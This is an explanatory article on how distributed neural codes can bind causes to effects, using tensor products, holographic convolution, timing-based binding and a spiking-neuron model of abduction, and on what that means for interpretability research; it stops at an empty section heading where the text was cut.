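# How neural networks represent causal relations across many units, and what that means for interpreting them

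## What does it mean to represent a causal relation across many units?

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Some of these networks can answer questions about what a drug does or why a bridge fell, so they presumably hold information about what causes what. Yet in most of them no single unit stands for "smoking causes cancer". If a network has this information, it lies in a pattern across many units. Cognitive scientists studied such patterns in the 1980s as a possible basis for human thought. Researchers who interpret language models now start with a trained network and have to work out what its patterns mean. To find "A causes B" in those patterns, they first need to decide what would count as finding it.

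### Units, patterns and two ways of coding

Each unit has a value, called its activation. A typical unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by a number called the weight of that connection, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function. The weights change during training and then usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The activations of *n* units, written as a list, form a vector, which can also be treated as a point in a space with *n* dimensions.

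Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe two ways for such a list to stand for things. A local representation uses one unit for each item. In a distributed representation each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Here are four items in both codes, with six units and invented patterns:

| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
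|---|---|---|
| cigarette smoke | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| asbestos dust | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| lung cancer | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 |
| tuberculosis | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |

An active third unit means lung cancer in the local code, but in the distributed code it could mean either smoke or lung cancer, and you need the other units to tell which. Six units can represent at most six items in a local code, but up to 20 in a distributed code where each item is a different pattern with three units on.

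Because patterns overlap, what the network learns about one thing also affects its output for others. Suppose all weights start at zero, and the network learns that smoke is harmful to breathe by adding 1 to the weight from each of smoke's active units to an output unit for "harmful to breathe". Smoke now sends that output unit 3. Asbestos dust, about which the network has learned nothing, sends 2, lung cancer sends 1, and tuberculosis sends 0. In the local code, only smoke would have any effect. Hinton and colleagues make the same point with apes: a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate for gorillas if the two patterns are similar. This effect is generalization when it helps, and what they call interference when it does harm, as with the 1 for lung cancer.

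Whether a code is "local" or "distributed" depends on which concept is being considered. The first unit in the table is active for both smoke and asbestos dust, so it is a local code for "harmful thing in the air". Individual units can therefore be meaningful even in a network that has no unit for lung cancer.

Neuroscientists call a cell that would stand for one complex thing by itself a grandmother cell. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the name began as a joke, and that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give them all orthogonal codes (codes at right angles to each other), so some codes must overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition. It differs from spreading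 one concept over many neurons, although the two commonly occur together.

The table so far codes individual things, but a causal relation also assigns them the roles of cause and effect. Adding the patterns for smoke and lung cancer gives 1 1 2 0 1 1 in either order, so the sum doesn't show which one is the cause. Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, raise this difficulty with "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which have the same people and relation but different roles. A code for causes must have some way of joining each item to its role, which is called binding.

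### What a causal relation adds to an association

An example from the philosopher Paul Thagard shows why the direction of a causal relation matters. Doctors prescribe isoniazid for tuberculosis, so people who take it are much more likely to have the disease than people picked at random. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 100 have tuberculosis. Of those, 90 take isoniazid, and 10 healthy people also take it as a precaution. The probability of tuberculosis is therefore 90% among people who take the drug, which is 90 times the 1% rate in the whole town, even though the drug doesn't cause the disease.

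The probability of taking Isoniazid is 1% in the town and 90% among the sick, so the association is just as strong in the other direction. Association is symmetric, meaning that if B is more probable given A, then A is more probable given B. The four figures therefore don't show that the disease led to the prescription. A causal relation has a direction, and it also implies what would happen if someone intervened to change the cause.

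The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the common-sense idea that if C is a cause of E, then changing C "in the right way" should change E. Low atmospheric pressure, for example, both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm. If an experimenter turns the needle by hand whenever the pressure drops, the needle and the storm will still go together, even though the needle doesn't cause the storm. To test whether it does, the experimenter has to move the needle for a reason unrelated to the pressure. Even then, the manipulation itself may affect E without going through C, as when patients given a useless drug recover because they expect to. An intervention in the strict sense is therefore a "surgical" change, meaning that if E changes at all, it changes only by a route that goes through C.

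Medical trials try to come close to this, and some have tested Isoniazid. *Updates on the risk factors for latent tuberculosis reactivation and their managements* reports that the largest enrolled about 28,000 people with a positive skin test for tuberculosis and fibrotic lesions. Compared with a placebo, which controls for the expectation effect, three months of Isoniazid cut the risk of tuberculosis over five years by 21%, six months by 65% and twelve months by 75%. This doesn't conflict with the invented town, where the drug is associated with more tuberculosis, because the two findings answer different questions.

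A structural causal model puts direction and intervention into equations. It has a set of variables and, for each variable that has causes in the model, an equation that says how those causes produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, where two of the equations are

Flame = Gas level × Igniter  
Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. We intervene on the flame by replacing its equation with a fixed value, say Flame = 1. Someone might do this by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. Solving the equations again gives rare meat, while the gas stays at 3. The intervention can change the flame's effects but not its causes. An ordinary algebraic equation has no such direction, so we could rearrange it to compute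 the gas from the flame.

This view treats causation as difference-making. Other philosophers think causation requires a continuous process between cause and effect, or a mechanism. A network might encode causation in one of these senses but not another.

People often reason from effects to causes. Abduction is inference from something puzzling to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, a doctor who sees a patient with a cough of several weeks and a shadow on the X-ray may suspect tuberculosis. This kind of inference depends on getting the causal direction right. A bottle of isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, on the bedside table is good evidence of tuberculosis because the disease would explain the bottle, not the other way around.

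### Two senses of "causal"

Calling a pattern in a network "causal" can mean that it represents a causal relation in the world, such as that smoking causes cancer, or that it affects what the network does next. Hinton and colleagues use the second sense when they write of the "causal effects" of the pattern for chimpanzees, meaning its influence on other units.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that interpretability researchers use philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries information, and its content, which is what the information is about. This distinction separates a causal relation that a network represents, which is content, from the effect of an activation, which is a property of the vehicle.

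Either can occur without the other. A pattern that encodes which language a text is in may change every word of a model's output, though its content is not causal. A pattern from which an outsider could read "smoking causes cancer" may have no effect on the output. Only the content can be true or false. For example, a network might represent that isoniazid causes tuberculosis, which is false, while that representation actually makes the network advise a patient against the drug.

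The confusion is tempting because the same logic applies at both levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to the inside of language models. The question on the lowest rung is whether an activation correlates with some behaviour. On the next, it is whether changing the activation changes the behaviour, and on the highest, whether a different activation would have led to a different output for the same input. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. The paper's running example is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. An activation may predict refusal very well only because something in an earlier layer causes both, roughly as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it. A researcher can therefore make Thagard's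 mistake about a network even when the network's representation of tuberculosis is free of it.

### Three places where a relation may sit

If we give a language model the sentence "The doctor prescribed Isoniazid because the patient had tuberculosis" and ask what led to the prescription, the input already states the causal relation. The network has to carry that relation in its activations while it processes the text, and it could do the same with an invented drug and disease. Finding the relation in the activations therefore shows that the network can read a sentence containing "because", but it reveals little about what the network has learned about medicine.

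If a model is asked why people take Isoniazid, with no other text in the prompt, any correct answer must come from its weights. According to Hinton and colleagues, a pattern stored this way does not exist anywhere in the network while it is inactive. The connections allow the network to recreate the pattern, and because each connection helps store many patterns, no single pattern has a particular location. *Distributed vs. local representation* also notes that one set of weights ordinarily holds many associations. A researcher who records activations can therefore see a stored relation as a pattern only when some input activates it.

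In the last case, the input contains data but no statement of the causal relation. A table lists, for each of a thousand patients, whether they took the drug and whether they fell ill, and the network has to work out what causes what. Since the relation is not already in the text or the weights, the weights must hold some procedure for inferring it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, correlations or experimental results can be used to determine which causal models fit, but several may fit. The figures from the invented town fit both a model in which the drug causes the disease and one in which the disease causes the prescription. If a network picks the right model from those figures, it has probably used knowledge about isoniazid stored in its weights, because the column was labeled "Isoniazid".

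### What would count as finding it?

Most recent work on this concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A feature is a direction or other component of the activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input. Williams and colleagues rightly complain that researchers also use the word "feature" for the property itself.

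To look for a feature, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. For example, a probe could multiply the six activations of the distributed code in the table above by −1, 0, 1, −1, 1 and 0, then add the results. The sum is 2 for lung cancer, 0 for smoke and tuberculosis, and −2 for asbestos dust. A probe that answers "lung cancer" whenever the sum exceeds 1 is right on all four items, though no unit stands for lung cancer. In an intervention on activations, a researcher replaces, removes or adds part of an activation while the network runs, to see what changes downstream.

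How much of this counts as finding a representation depends on what "representation" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways several disciplines use the word into three levels. At the first level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a form that later stages could use. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form too tangled for a simple readout to recover. At the third, the system must use the state. The paper does not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

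For causal relations, the first level, carrying the information, is too easy to meet. When a prompt contains the words "smoking causes cancer", almost any state that preserves the prompt carries the relation, even in scrambled form. This level also can't account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues point out that someone wearing glasses that flip the image has as much information about the scene as anyone else, but still reaches to the wrong side. Similarly, a network that has the causal relation between Isoniazid and tuberculosis backwards may carry every fact about who takes what, and the mistake shows only in what the network does with that information. We therefore say that a network uses a representation if changing it changes later computation in the way its content predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes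 what an outsider can decode from what later stages use.

There is some evidence that such a change can affect one thing in a distributed code and spare the rest. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) examined networks trained on eleven small cognitive tasks and tried to disable each of two tasks without harming the other: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks whose units use a smooth, saturating function (tanh), removing whole units failed completely, scoring 0.00 on their index of selective damage. Rotating the space of activations and then removing a set of the new directions raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47. The tasks were therefore separated along directions that did not line up with individual units. But Saha,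 Bergen and Khosla deliberately chose two tasks that have no computation in common. "Smoking causes cancer" and "asbestos causes cancer" have a great deal in common, so there is less reason to expect them to be as separable.

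## How can one vector record which event is the cause?

A sum of the patterns for smoking and cancer doesn't record which is the cause. Adding a third pattern for "causes" doesn't help, because "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking" both include it. The two sentences therefore produce the same vector, and no later layer can recover the difference from identical input. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods for interpreting language models assume that an activation vector is a sum of concept vectors. Such a sum can't distinguish "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P".

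A network could record which event is the cause by using one vector for smoking as a cause and an unrelated vector for smoking as an effect. It would then have to learn a separate vector for every combination of item and role, which McCoy and colleagues think is unlikely in language models. It could learn fewer vectors by computing the vector for "smoking as cause" from one vector for smoking and one for cause.

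### Multiplying fillers by roles

In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a rule for encoding roles such as cause and effect in a vector, partly in reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that connectionist networks could not represent structured thoughts. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "smoking causes cancer", smoking fills the role of cause and cancer fills the role of effect. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every element of the filler vector by every element of the role vector. The result is called the tensor product (or, for two vectors, the outer product), and it needs one unit for each pair of elements. The vector for the whole statement is the sum of its bindings.

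Let smoking be (1, 0) and cancer (0, 1), and let the role of cause be (0.71, 0.71) and the role of effect (0.71, −0.71). Smoking as cause is then a matrix with 0.71 and 0.71 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. Cancer as effect has zeros in the top row, and 0.71 and −0.71 in the bottom row. Adding these two matrices gives the left-hand matrix below. Making cancer the cause and smoking the effect gives the right-hand one.

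| | Smoking causes cancer | Cancer causes smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Bottom row | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |

Every entry is non-zero in both matrices. Multiplying a matrix by the cause vector gives the cause. For "smoking causes cancer", the top row gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, which is 1 apart from rounding error, and the bottom row gives 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for smoking. The same multiplication on the other matrix gives (0, 1), the vector for cancer. This step, called unbinding, uses only weighted sums, so one layer of connections can do it.

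Unbinding is this simple because the two role vectors are at right angles, so multiplying by the cause vector removes cancer, which is bound to the effect vector. Suppose instead that cause is (1, 0) and effect is (0.6, 0.8). The matrix for "smoking causes cancer" now has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the cause vector gives (1, 0.6), which is smoking with some cancer mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), which is smoking alone, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with cause and 0 with effect. Finding this vector requires knowing both role vectors. A vector like this exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Having *n* independent vectors requires at least *n* units. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be very accurate in practice without independence.

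Roles record which event is the cause within one statement, but the original ambiguity returns when a network adds two statements together. The sum of the matrices for "smoking causes cancer" and "rain causes floods" doesn't record which cause goes with which effect, so it is the same as the sum for "smoking causes floods" and "rain causes cancer". Smolensky notes the same limit for the two-letter strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, which cannot all have independent codes however the bindings are coded. A network can avoid this by keeping the statements in different places or at different times, or by binding each whole statement to its own additional vector before adding them.

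### Keeping the code the same length

With vectors of 512 elements for fillers and roles, a tensor product needs 512 × 512 = 262,144 units. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, binds two vectors of *n* elements into a third vector that also has *n* elements. The operation is circular convolution. For a role vector *c* and a filler vector *x*, element *j* of the result *t* is

*t*ⱼ = Σₖ *c*ₖ *x*ⱼ₋ₖ, with *k* running from 0 to *n* − 1,

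where the subscripts wrap around, so that −1 means *n* − 1. It uses the same products as the tensor product, but adds them up in groups of *n*. Take three-element vectors, with (0.9, 0.3, −0.3) for cause and (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) for smoking:

*t*₀ = *c*₀*x*₀ + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₁*x*₂ = 0.18 − 0.27 − 0.12 = −0.21  
*t*₁ = *c*₁*x*₀ + *c*₀*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ = 0.06 + 0.81 + 0.12 = 0.99  
*t*₂ = *c*₂*x*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₀*x*₂ = −0.06 + 0.27 − 0.36 = −0.15

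Nine products have become three sums, so some information has gone. A related operation, circular correlation, gets most of the filler back:

*y*ⱼ = Σₖ *c*ₖ *t*ₖ₊ⱼ

With these numbers it gives (0.15, 0.91, −0.50), which is close to the original (0.2, 0.9, −0.4). Substituting the formula for *t* into the formula for *y* shows why. Each element of *y* is the matching element of *x* times *c*₀² + *c*₁² + *c*₂², which is 0.99 here, plus the sum of the other two elements of *x* times *c*₀*c*₁ + *c*₁*c*₂ + *c*₂*c*₀, which is 0.27 − 0.09 − 0.27 = −0.09. The second multiplier is small because its terms have different signs and largely cancel, which the squares can't do because they are all positive. These numbers are convenient, and three random numbers would often do much worse. Plate uses random vectors with hundreds or thousands of elements, for which the terms cancel more reliably.

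Convolution gives the same result whichever vector comes first, so a network that convolved smoking directly with cancer would store an association with no direction. It needs the role vectors to mark which is the cause. Plate encounters this problem when sketching how such codes could support probabilistic reasoning. A memory that stores evidence convolved with a hypothesis can't distinguish the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis from the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, though the two usually differ.

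The code for "smoking causes cancer" is cause convolved with smoking, plus effect convolved with cancer. Correlating it with the cause vector gives a rough copy of smoking plus whatever the other pair contributes. To clean up the rough copy, the system compares it with every stored vector and picks the one with the largest dot product (multiply matching elements, then add). This step, called cleanup, needs a separate memory that contains every item the system might have to return. In the three-element example with only one pair, the rough copy scores 1.05 against smoking and −0.28 against a cancer vector of (0.9, −0.3, 0.3), so the system picks smoking.

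### Where the noise comes from

When you ask for the cause, the effect pair turns into a vector unlike any in the memory. Its dot product with any stored vector is a sum of *n* small products with random signs, so it has a mean of zero and a variance of about 1/*n*. Each further pair adds about the same variance, while the right answer's score stays near 1 (before any rescaling of the code). Nine irrelevant pairs add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13 when *n* is 512 and about 0.07 when *n* is 2,048. The noise grows with the square root of the number of pairs and shrinks with the square root of *n*.

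Plate fits an approximate formula for the dimension that a system needs:

*n* ≈ 4.5 (*k* + 0.7) ln(*m* / 30*q*⁴)

Here *k* is the number of pairs, *m* the number of stored vectors and *q* the acceptable probability of making any error in finding all the pairs. With a thousand stored vectors and *q* at 1%, two pairs need about 270 elements and ten pairs about 1,060. With a million stored vectors, two pairs would need only about 350. Storing more vectors requires few extra elements because the code only has to identify each item, not reproduce it. Identifying three pairs drawn from 1,024 items takes under 60 bits, which fit easily in 512 numbers.

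The formula assumes that the stored vectors are unrelated and that none appears in more than one pair. Similar vectors raise the error rate, so a system that should return "smoking" is more likely to return "passive smoking" than "rain". That error is milder, but it would still mislead a reader who wants to know exactly which cause the network represents.

Convolution also has an exact inverse for almost any vector, but Plate advises against using it unless the vectors have a special form. Convolution multiplies the frequency components of two vectors, so the exact inverse divides by the components of one of them. Where a component is close to zero, the division amplifies the noise from the other pairs. Correlation is only an approximate inverse, but it avoids that division.

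The holographic code is more compact than the tensor product, but it is inexact and needs cleanup. *Cognition with Neurons* (Eliasmith, 2005) shows that it can work in simulated spiking neurons, using a network of about 20,000 neurons and vectors of 100 elements. The network codes "if there's a vowel, then there's an even number" by binding "vowel" to the role of antecedent and "even" to the role of consequent. It has to learn to turn such rules into the answers people usually give in a reasoning puzzle. In one stage of a run, the two correct items scored 0.56 and 0.48 on cleanup, and the next best of the 19 stored vectors scored 0.055. A simulation of abduction uses the same kind of code. The arithmetic is the same for "if" as for "causes", so something besides the binding has to make a role mean "cause".

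### Explaining why one thing causes another

A causal relation is often itself the effect of something else, as in "DNA damage is why smoking causes cancer". With tensor products, the inner statement, "smoking causes cancer", is already a matrix, and binding it to the outer role of effect multiplies its size again, to about 134 million units for 512-element vectors. A holographic code for the inner statement has 512 elements, just like the code for smoking, so the network can bind it to the outer role in the usual way.

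Plate tested this with "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", using vectors of 512 elements. The code for each statement also contains a vector for its verb. The memory held vectors for all the people, foods, roles and statements in the example, and he deliberately made several of these vectors similar.

| Question | Best match | Next two |
|---|---|---|
| What was the cause? | hunger, 0.50 | state, 0.39; thirst, 0.33 |
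| What did it cause? | "Mark ate the fish", 0.63 | "John ate", 0.46; eat, 0.43 |
| In what it caused, who ate? | Mark, 0.27 | Paul, 0.23; Luke, 0.22 |
| In what it caused, what did he eat? | the fish, 0.39 | fish, 0.24; food, 0.23 |

All four answers are right, but Mark scores only 0.04 higher than Paul. If the system first cleans up the inner statement and then looks up who ate, Mark scores 0.62 and the runner-up, John, scores 0.47. This cleanup requires "Mark ate the fish" to be in memory already, so a system given a new explanation must either store a clean copy of its inner statement or use the noisier answer.

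Nesting also brings back the problem with order. One example is "the fact that smoking causes cancer is the reason why warnings cause lower sales". Cancer is the effect within the outer cause, so the code convolves it with the effect vector and then with the cause vector. Warnings are the cause within the outer effect, so the code convolves them with the cause vector and then with the effect vector. Convolving with the two role vectors gives the same result in either order, so cancer and warnings have the same combined role. The vector for the whole sentence therefore also represents "the fact that smoking causes warnings is the reason why cancer causes lower sales".

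Plate recommends giving each kind of relation its own role vectors, so that the eater in "eat" has a different role from the cause in "cause". This removes most such confusions, but not those where a relation is nested in two places inside another relation of the same kind. He leaves open whether the remaining confusions matter in practice. They matter more for causal explanation than for most subjects, since a chain of "why" questions nests causal relations inside one another. One remedy is to shuffle the elements of the two vectors in different fixed ways before convolving them, so that their order affects the result. Tensor products don't have the problem, because each multiplication gets its own dimension of the array.

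### Using timing instead of multiplication

Holyoak and Hummel, who raised the "John loves Mary" difficulty, prefer to leave the patterns for items and roles unchanged. Their model of analogical reasoning, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), binds an item to a role by having their units fire at the same time. Hummel and Holyoak (2005), in *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, describe objects and roles as patterns over units for their features. For "smoking causes cancer", the units for smoking would fire together with those for cause, and a moment later the units for cancer would fire together with those for effect. For "cancer causes smoking", the same units would fire, but those for cancer would fire with cause and those for smoking with effect. If you averaged the activity over the whole cycle, you would lose the direction of the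 relation.

This method predicts a limit on how much a mind can hold at once. Hummel and Holyoak cite evidence that neurons involved in binding fire about every 25 milliseconds, with a precision of 4 to 6 milliseconds, so only about four to six pairs can take turns firing without overlapping. Since a causal statement with one cause and one effect uses two pairs, a person could actively compare two or three such statements. This roughly fits what people can do. The vector codes above have no comparable built-in limit, although noise eventually sets one.

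Timing can't store a relation while the network is inactive, so for long-term memory LISA adds units that each stand for one item in one role, such as "John as lover". Above them, another unit stands for the whole statement. To nest "John loves Sally" inside "Sally knows that John loves Sally", LISA lets the inner statement fill the role of the thing known. The same method would let "smoking causes cancer" fill the role of effect, with DNA damage as the cause. The stored part of LISA is much easier to read than a tensor product because each binding has its own unit.

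### Units that respond to combinations

Units that each stand for an event in a particular role can also solve the binding problem without using timing. If cause is (1, 0) and effect is (0, 1), Smolensky's method represents "smoking causes cancer" with a 1 for smoking as cause, a 1 for cancer as effect, and zeros for smoking as effect and cancer as cause. This is conjunctive coding, which Smolensky treats as a special case of the tensor product.

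The standard objection to using units for combinations is that it takes too many of them. A thousand events in two roles need only 2,000 units, but one unit for every ordered pair of different events would take 999,000. In *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, O'Reilly and Busby reply that each unit can respond to many combinations. They describe scenes with two objects that differ in colour (red, green or blue) and shape (square, circle or triangle). Six units, one for each colour and shape, can't distinguish a red square and green circle from a red circle and green square. Adding a seventh unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle distinguishes these two scenes, and every other pair that the six units can't.

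They also trained a network to answer questions about two objects on a four-by-four grid, such as where one was relative to the other. It had 200 hidden units for more than 62,400 possible inputs. When tested on familiar objects in new places, it was about 95% correct after training on about a quarter of the possible inputs, and about 80% correct after training on about a tenth. For objects it had never seen, its error rate stopped falling at about 15%. The network therefore learned a reusable way to bind objects to places, without a unit for each combination. But none of the questions required it to put one relation inside another, as an explanation of a causal relation does.

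Another objection, which also applies to tensor products, is that the same event can have unrelated representations as a cause and as an effect. The similarity of two bindings, measured by the dot product, is the similarity of their fillers multiplied by the similarity of their roles. In the matrices for smoking and cancer, the two roles have a similarity of zero, so smoking as cause and smoking as effect do too. A layer that learns to respond to smoking as a cause may therefore not respond to smoking as an effect. LISA avoids this because the same smoking units are active in both cases. A designer who uses multiplication can make the role vectors more alike, but then needs either the corrected unbinding vectors described above or a larger margin for noise.

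### What a reader needs

The matrix for "smoking causes cancer" has the numbers 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. Someone who has the cause vector can use it to recover smoking exactly, but someone who assumes that the first column holds the cause, as it would with local roles, gets (0.71, 0.71), an equal blend of smoking and cancer. If the network's designer had swapped the two role vectors, the same four numbers would mean that cancer causes smoking. The activations alone therefore don't determine which relation the network represents.

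In this small example, the top row still belongs to smoking and the bottom row to cancer. When the fillers are distributed too, no row belongs to a single event, and Smolensky describes the resulting patterns as "visually opaque". McCoy and colleagues add a step in which the network stretches, rotates and shifts the whole matrix to produce its final vector. A later layer can easily undo this transformation, but a person looking at the numbers sees no structure. Reading a holographic code also requires the stored vectors, because unbinding alone gives only a noisy copy.

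Someone without the role vectors could still use labelled examples to train a probe that tells these two statements apart. The top-right number minus the bottom-right number is 1.42 for "smoking causes cancer" and −1.42 for "cancer causes smoking", so the probe only has to check the sign. But it wouldn't reliably tell "rain causes floods" from "floods cause rain". Reading new statements requires the vectors for cause and effect. The designer of a hand-built network can look these up, but a researcher studying a trained network has to estimate them, which is possible only if training has produced such a code. McCoy and colleagues argue that it often does.

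## How did simulated neurons infer a cause from its effect?

A doctor who infers tuberculosis from a bottle of isoniazid on the bedside table is reasoning from an effect back to its cause. Thagard (1997) says in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* that when something surprises people, they naturally suppose a cause that would produce it. In *Models of Scientific Explanation* (2008), he and Abninder Litt describe a network of simulated neurons that does something similar, using Plate's holographic code.

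### From surprise to satisfaction

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the term "abduction" for this kind of inference in the nineteenth century. As Thagard (1989) explains, Peirce used "abduction" for forming a hypothesis and "hypothesis" for accepting one. Artificial intelligence researchers later used "abduction" for both, while philosophers usually call accepting a hypothesis "inference to the best explanation", Gilbert Harman's term. According to *Singular Compositional Abduction*, Harman held that such an inference is warranted only if it rules out rival hypotheses. A doctor who sees the bottle and thinks of tuberculosis has made an abduction in the weaker sense. To meet Harman's condition, the doctor would also have to rule out that the bottle belongs to a visitor or that the patient takes the drug as a precaution.

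Thagard writes the inference as the schema "T; H causes T; so maybe H", where T is the puzzling target and H is the hypothesis. For Thagard, T and H are patterns of activity in neurons, so they can represent images, sounds or smells as well as words. A radiologist might explain a shadow on an X-ray by picturing a tumour of a certain size in a certain place, without putting the thought into a sentence. "Causes" must then be a neural pattern too, and Thagard takes it to be an image schema, an abstract pattern drawn from perception and movement.

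He also gives emotion a role in the inference. The search for H starts when T is surprising, and it ends with a feeling of satisfaction when H explains T. The schema alone doesn't determine what needs explaining or when to stop, so a doctor following it could look for the cause of every object in the patient's room, and then for the cause of each cause.

### Computing with spiking neurons

Thagard and Litt built their model with the neural engineering framework, a method that Eliasmith had developed with Charles Anderson for making simulated neurons carry out a chosen calculation. These neurons communicate by spikes, brief pulses of voltage. Each neuron has a preferred direction, the direction of the vectors that excite it most. The neuron's total input is the dot product of a vector and the preferred direction, multiplied by a gain, plus a constant background current. The neuron fires faster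 as this total increases.

Suppose two neurons represent a single number *x* between −1 and 1. One fires at 50 + 50*x* spikes per second and the other at 50 − 50*x*. When *x* is 0.6, they fire at 80 and 20 spikes per second. Multiplying the first rate by 0.01 and the second by −0.01, then adding the results, gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. These multipliers are called decoding weights. Real neurons don't respond linearly (below some threshold they don't fire at all), so the framework uses large populations of varied neurons and decoding weights that keep the error small.

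Different decoding weights can extract other quantities from the same spikes. For example, doubling both weights gives 2*x*, and a population with enough variety in its responses can give a good approximation of *x*². The connection from one neuron to another combines the decoding of the first neuron's spikes, the calculation to perform, and the second neuron's preferred direction. A designer who knows the calculation can therefore work out the connection weights without training the network.

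Eliasmith uses a middle layer of spiking neurons to perform circular convolution, the operation that binds two vectors in Plate's code. Connections into this layer convert both vectors into their frequency components, and connections out of it multiply the matching components and convert the result back. Each neuron there has to respond to only two numbers at a time, one from each vector, however long the vectors are. Eliasmith takes this as a sign that the method will scale well.

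Thagard and Litt's model is also close in structure to Eliasmith's network for the Wason selection task, the reasoning puzzle mentioned earlier. People see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if there's a vowel on one side, there's an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number. More than 90% of people get it wrong, most often by choosing the vowel and the even number or the vowel alone. They do much better when the rule is realistic, such as one about what someone has permission to do. In Eliasmith's network, a context signal is 1 for the abstract version and −1 for the permission version, and the network learns a different way of transforming the rule for each value. After learning stops, changing only the context signal switches the network from the common wrong answer to the right one.

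Eliasmith also tested whether the network could apply what it had learned to a new rule. It learned from "a implies b" and "c implies d", with the context held constant, and then received "e implies f". The right answer was e and f together. When the output was compared with stored vectors, a step called cleanup, f scored 0.42, e scored 0.17, and the best wrong vector scored 0.14. Eliasmith concludes that the network had learned a systematic transformation, and the ranking supports him. But he also proposes using a simple threshold to decide what counts as an answer, and here it would have to fall between 0.14 and 0.17 to accept both e and f and reject everything else.

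### From a surprising b to the hypothesis a

Thagard and Litt gave their model three rules: a causes b, c causes d, and e causes f. The code for the first rule was a vector of 100 elements:

antecedent ⊛ a + relation ⊛ causes + consequent ⊛ b

The symbol ⊛ stands for circular convolution. The antecedent is the cause and the consequent is the effect. As an illustration, let a be "the patient has tuberculosis" and b be "there is isoniazid on the bedside table", although the letters had no such meanings in the simulation.

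The main populations had between 2,000 and 3,200 neurons each and represented vectors of 100 or 200 elements. Information in these populations was distributed at two levels, with each item represented by a pattern over the elements of a vector, and the vector by a pattern over thousands of neurons. Someone who recorded the spikes would need the decoding weights to recover the vector, and then the stored vectors to identify it as a. A much smaller population, for which 100 neurons would be enough, represented emotion as a single number on a scale from surprise to satisfaction.

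A sum of the three rules wouldn't show which cause goes with which effect, so the model first had to find the rule whose effect was b.

A run begins when b arrives and the emotion signal moves to surprise. This starts a search in an output population of 2,000 neurons, while other populations hold the rules and carry out the convolutions and correlations. A suitable rule must give something close to "causes" when correlated with the relation vector, and something close to b when correlated with the consequent vector. Only the first rule does both. Correlating that rule with the antecedent vector gives a noisy version of a, and the connections within the output population adjust until its activity settles on this pattern. The model then accepts a as its hypothesis if a scores clearly higher on cleanup than every other stored vector.

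Plate's noise estimates suggest that this should usually work. With 100 elements, the two irrelevant pairs in the rule add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the right answer scores close to 1 and competes with only five other fillers. Spiking neurons add some error, but the margin is large enough to tolerate it.

Once the model has inferred a, the emotion signal changes from surprise to satisfaction. The output population then produces a new vector that binds b to a role meaning "explained". When this vector settles, the emotion signal returns to neutral, learning stops and the neurons return to resting activity.

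| Stage | Emotion signal | Output population |
|---|---|---|
| b arrives | surprise | searches for the cause in a rule with b as its effect |
| the search settles | surprise | a |
| the model accepts a | satisfaction | "b is explained" |
| the run ends | neutral | resting activity |

The emotion signal therefore works like the context signal in the Wason model. It determines which calculation the same population performs.

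### What the designers supplied

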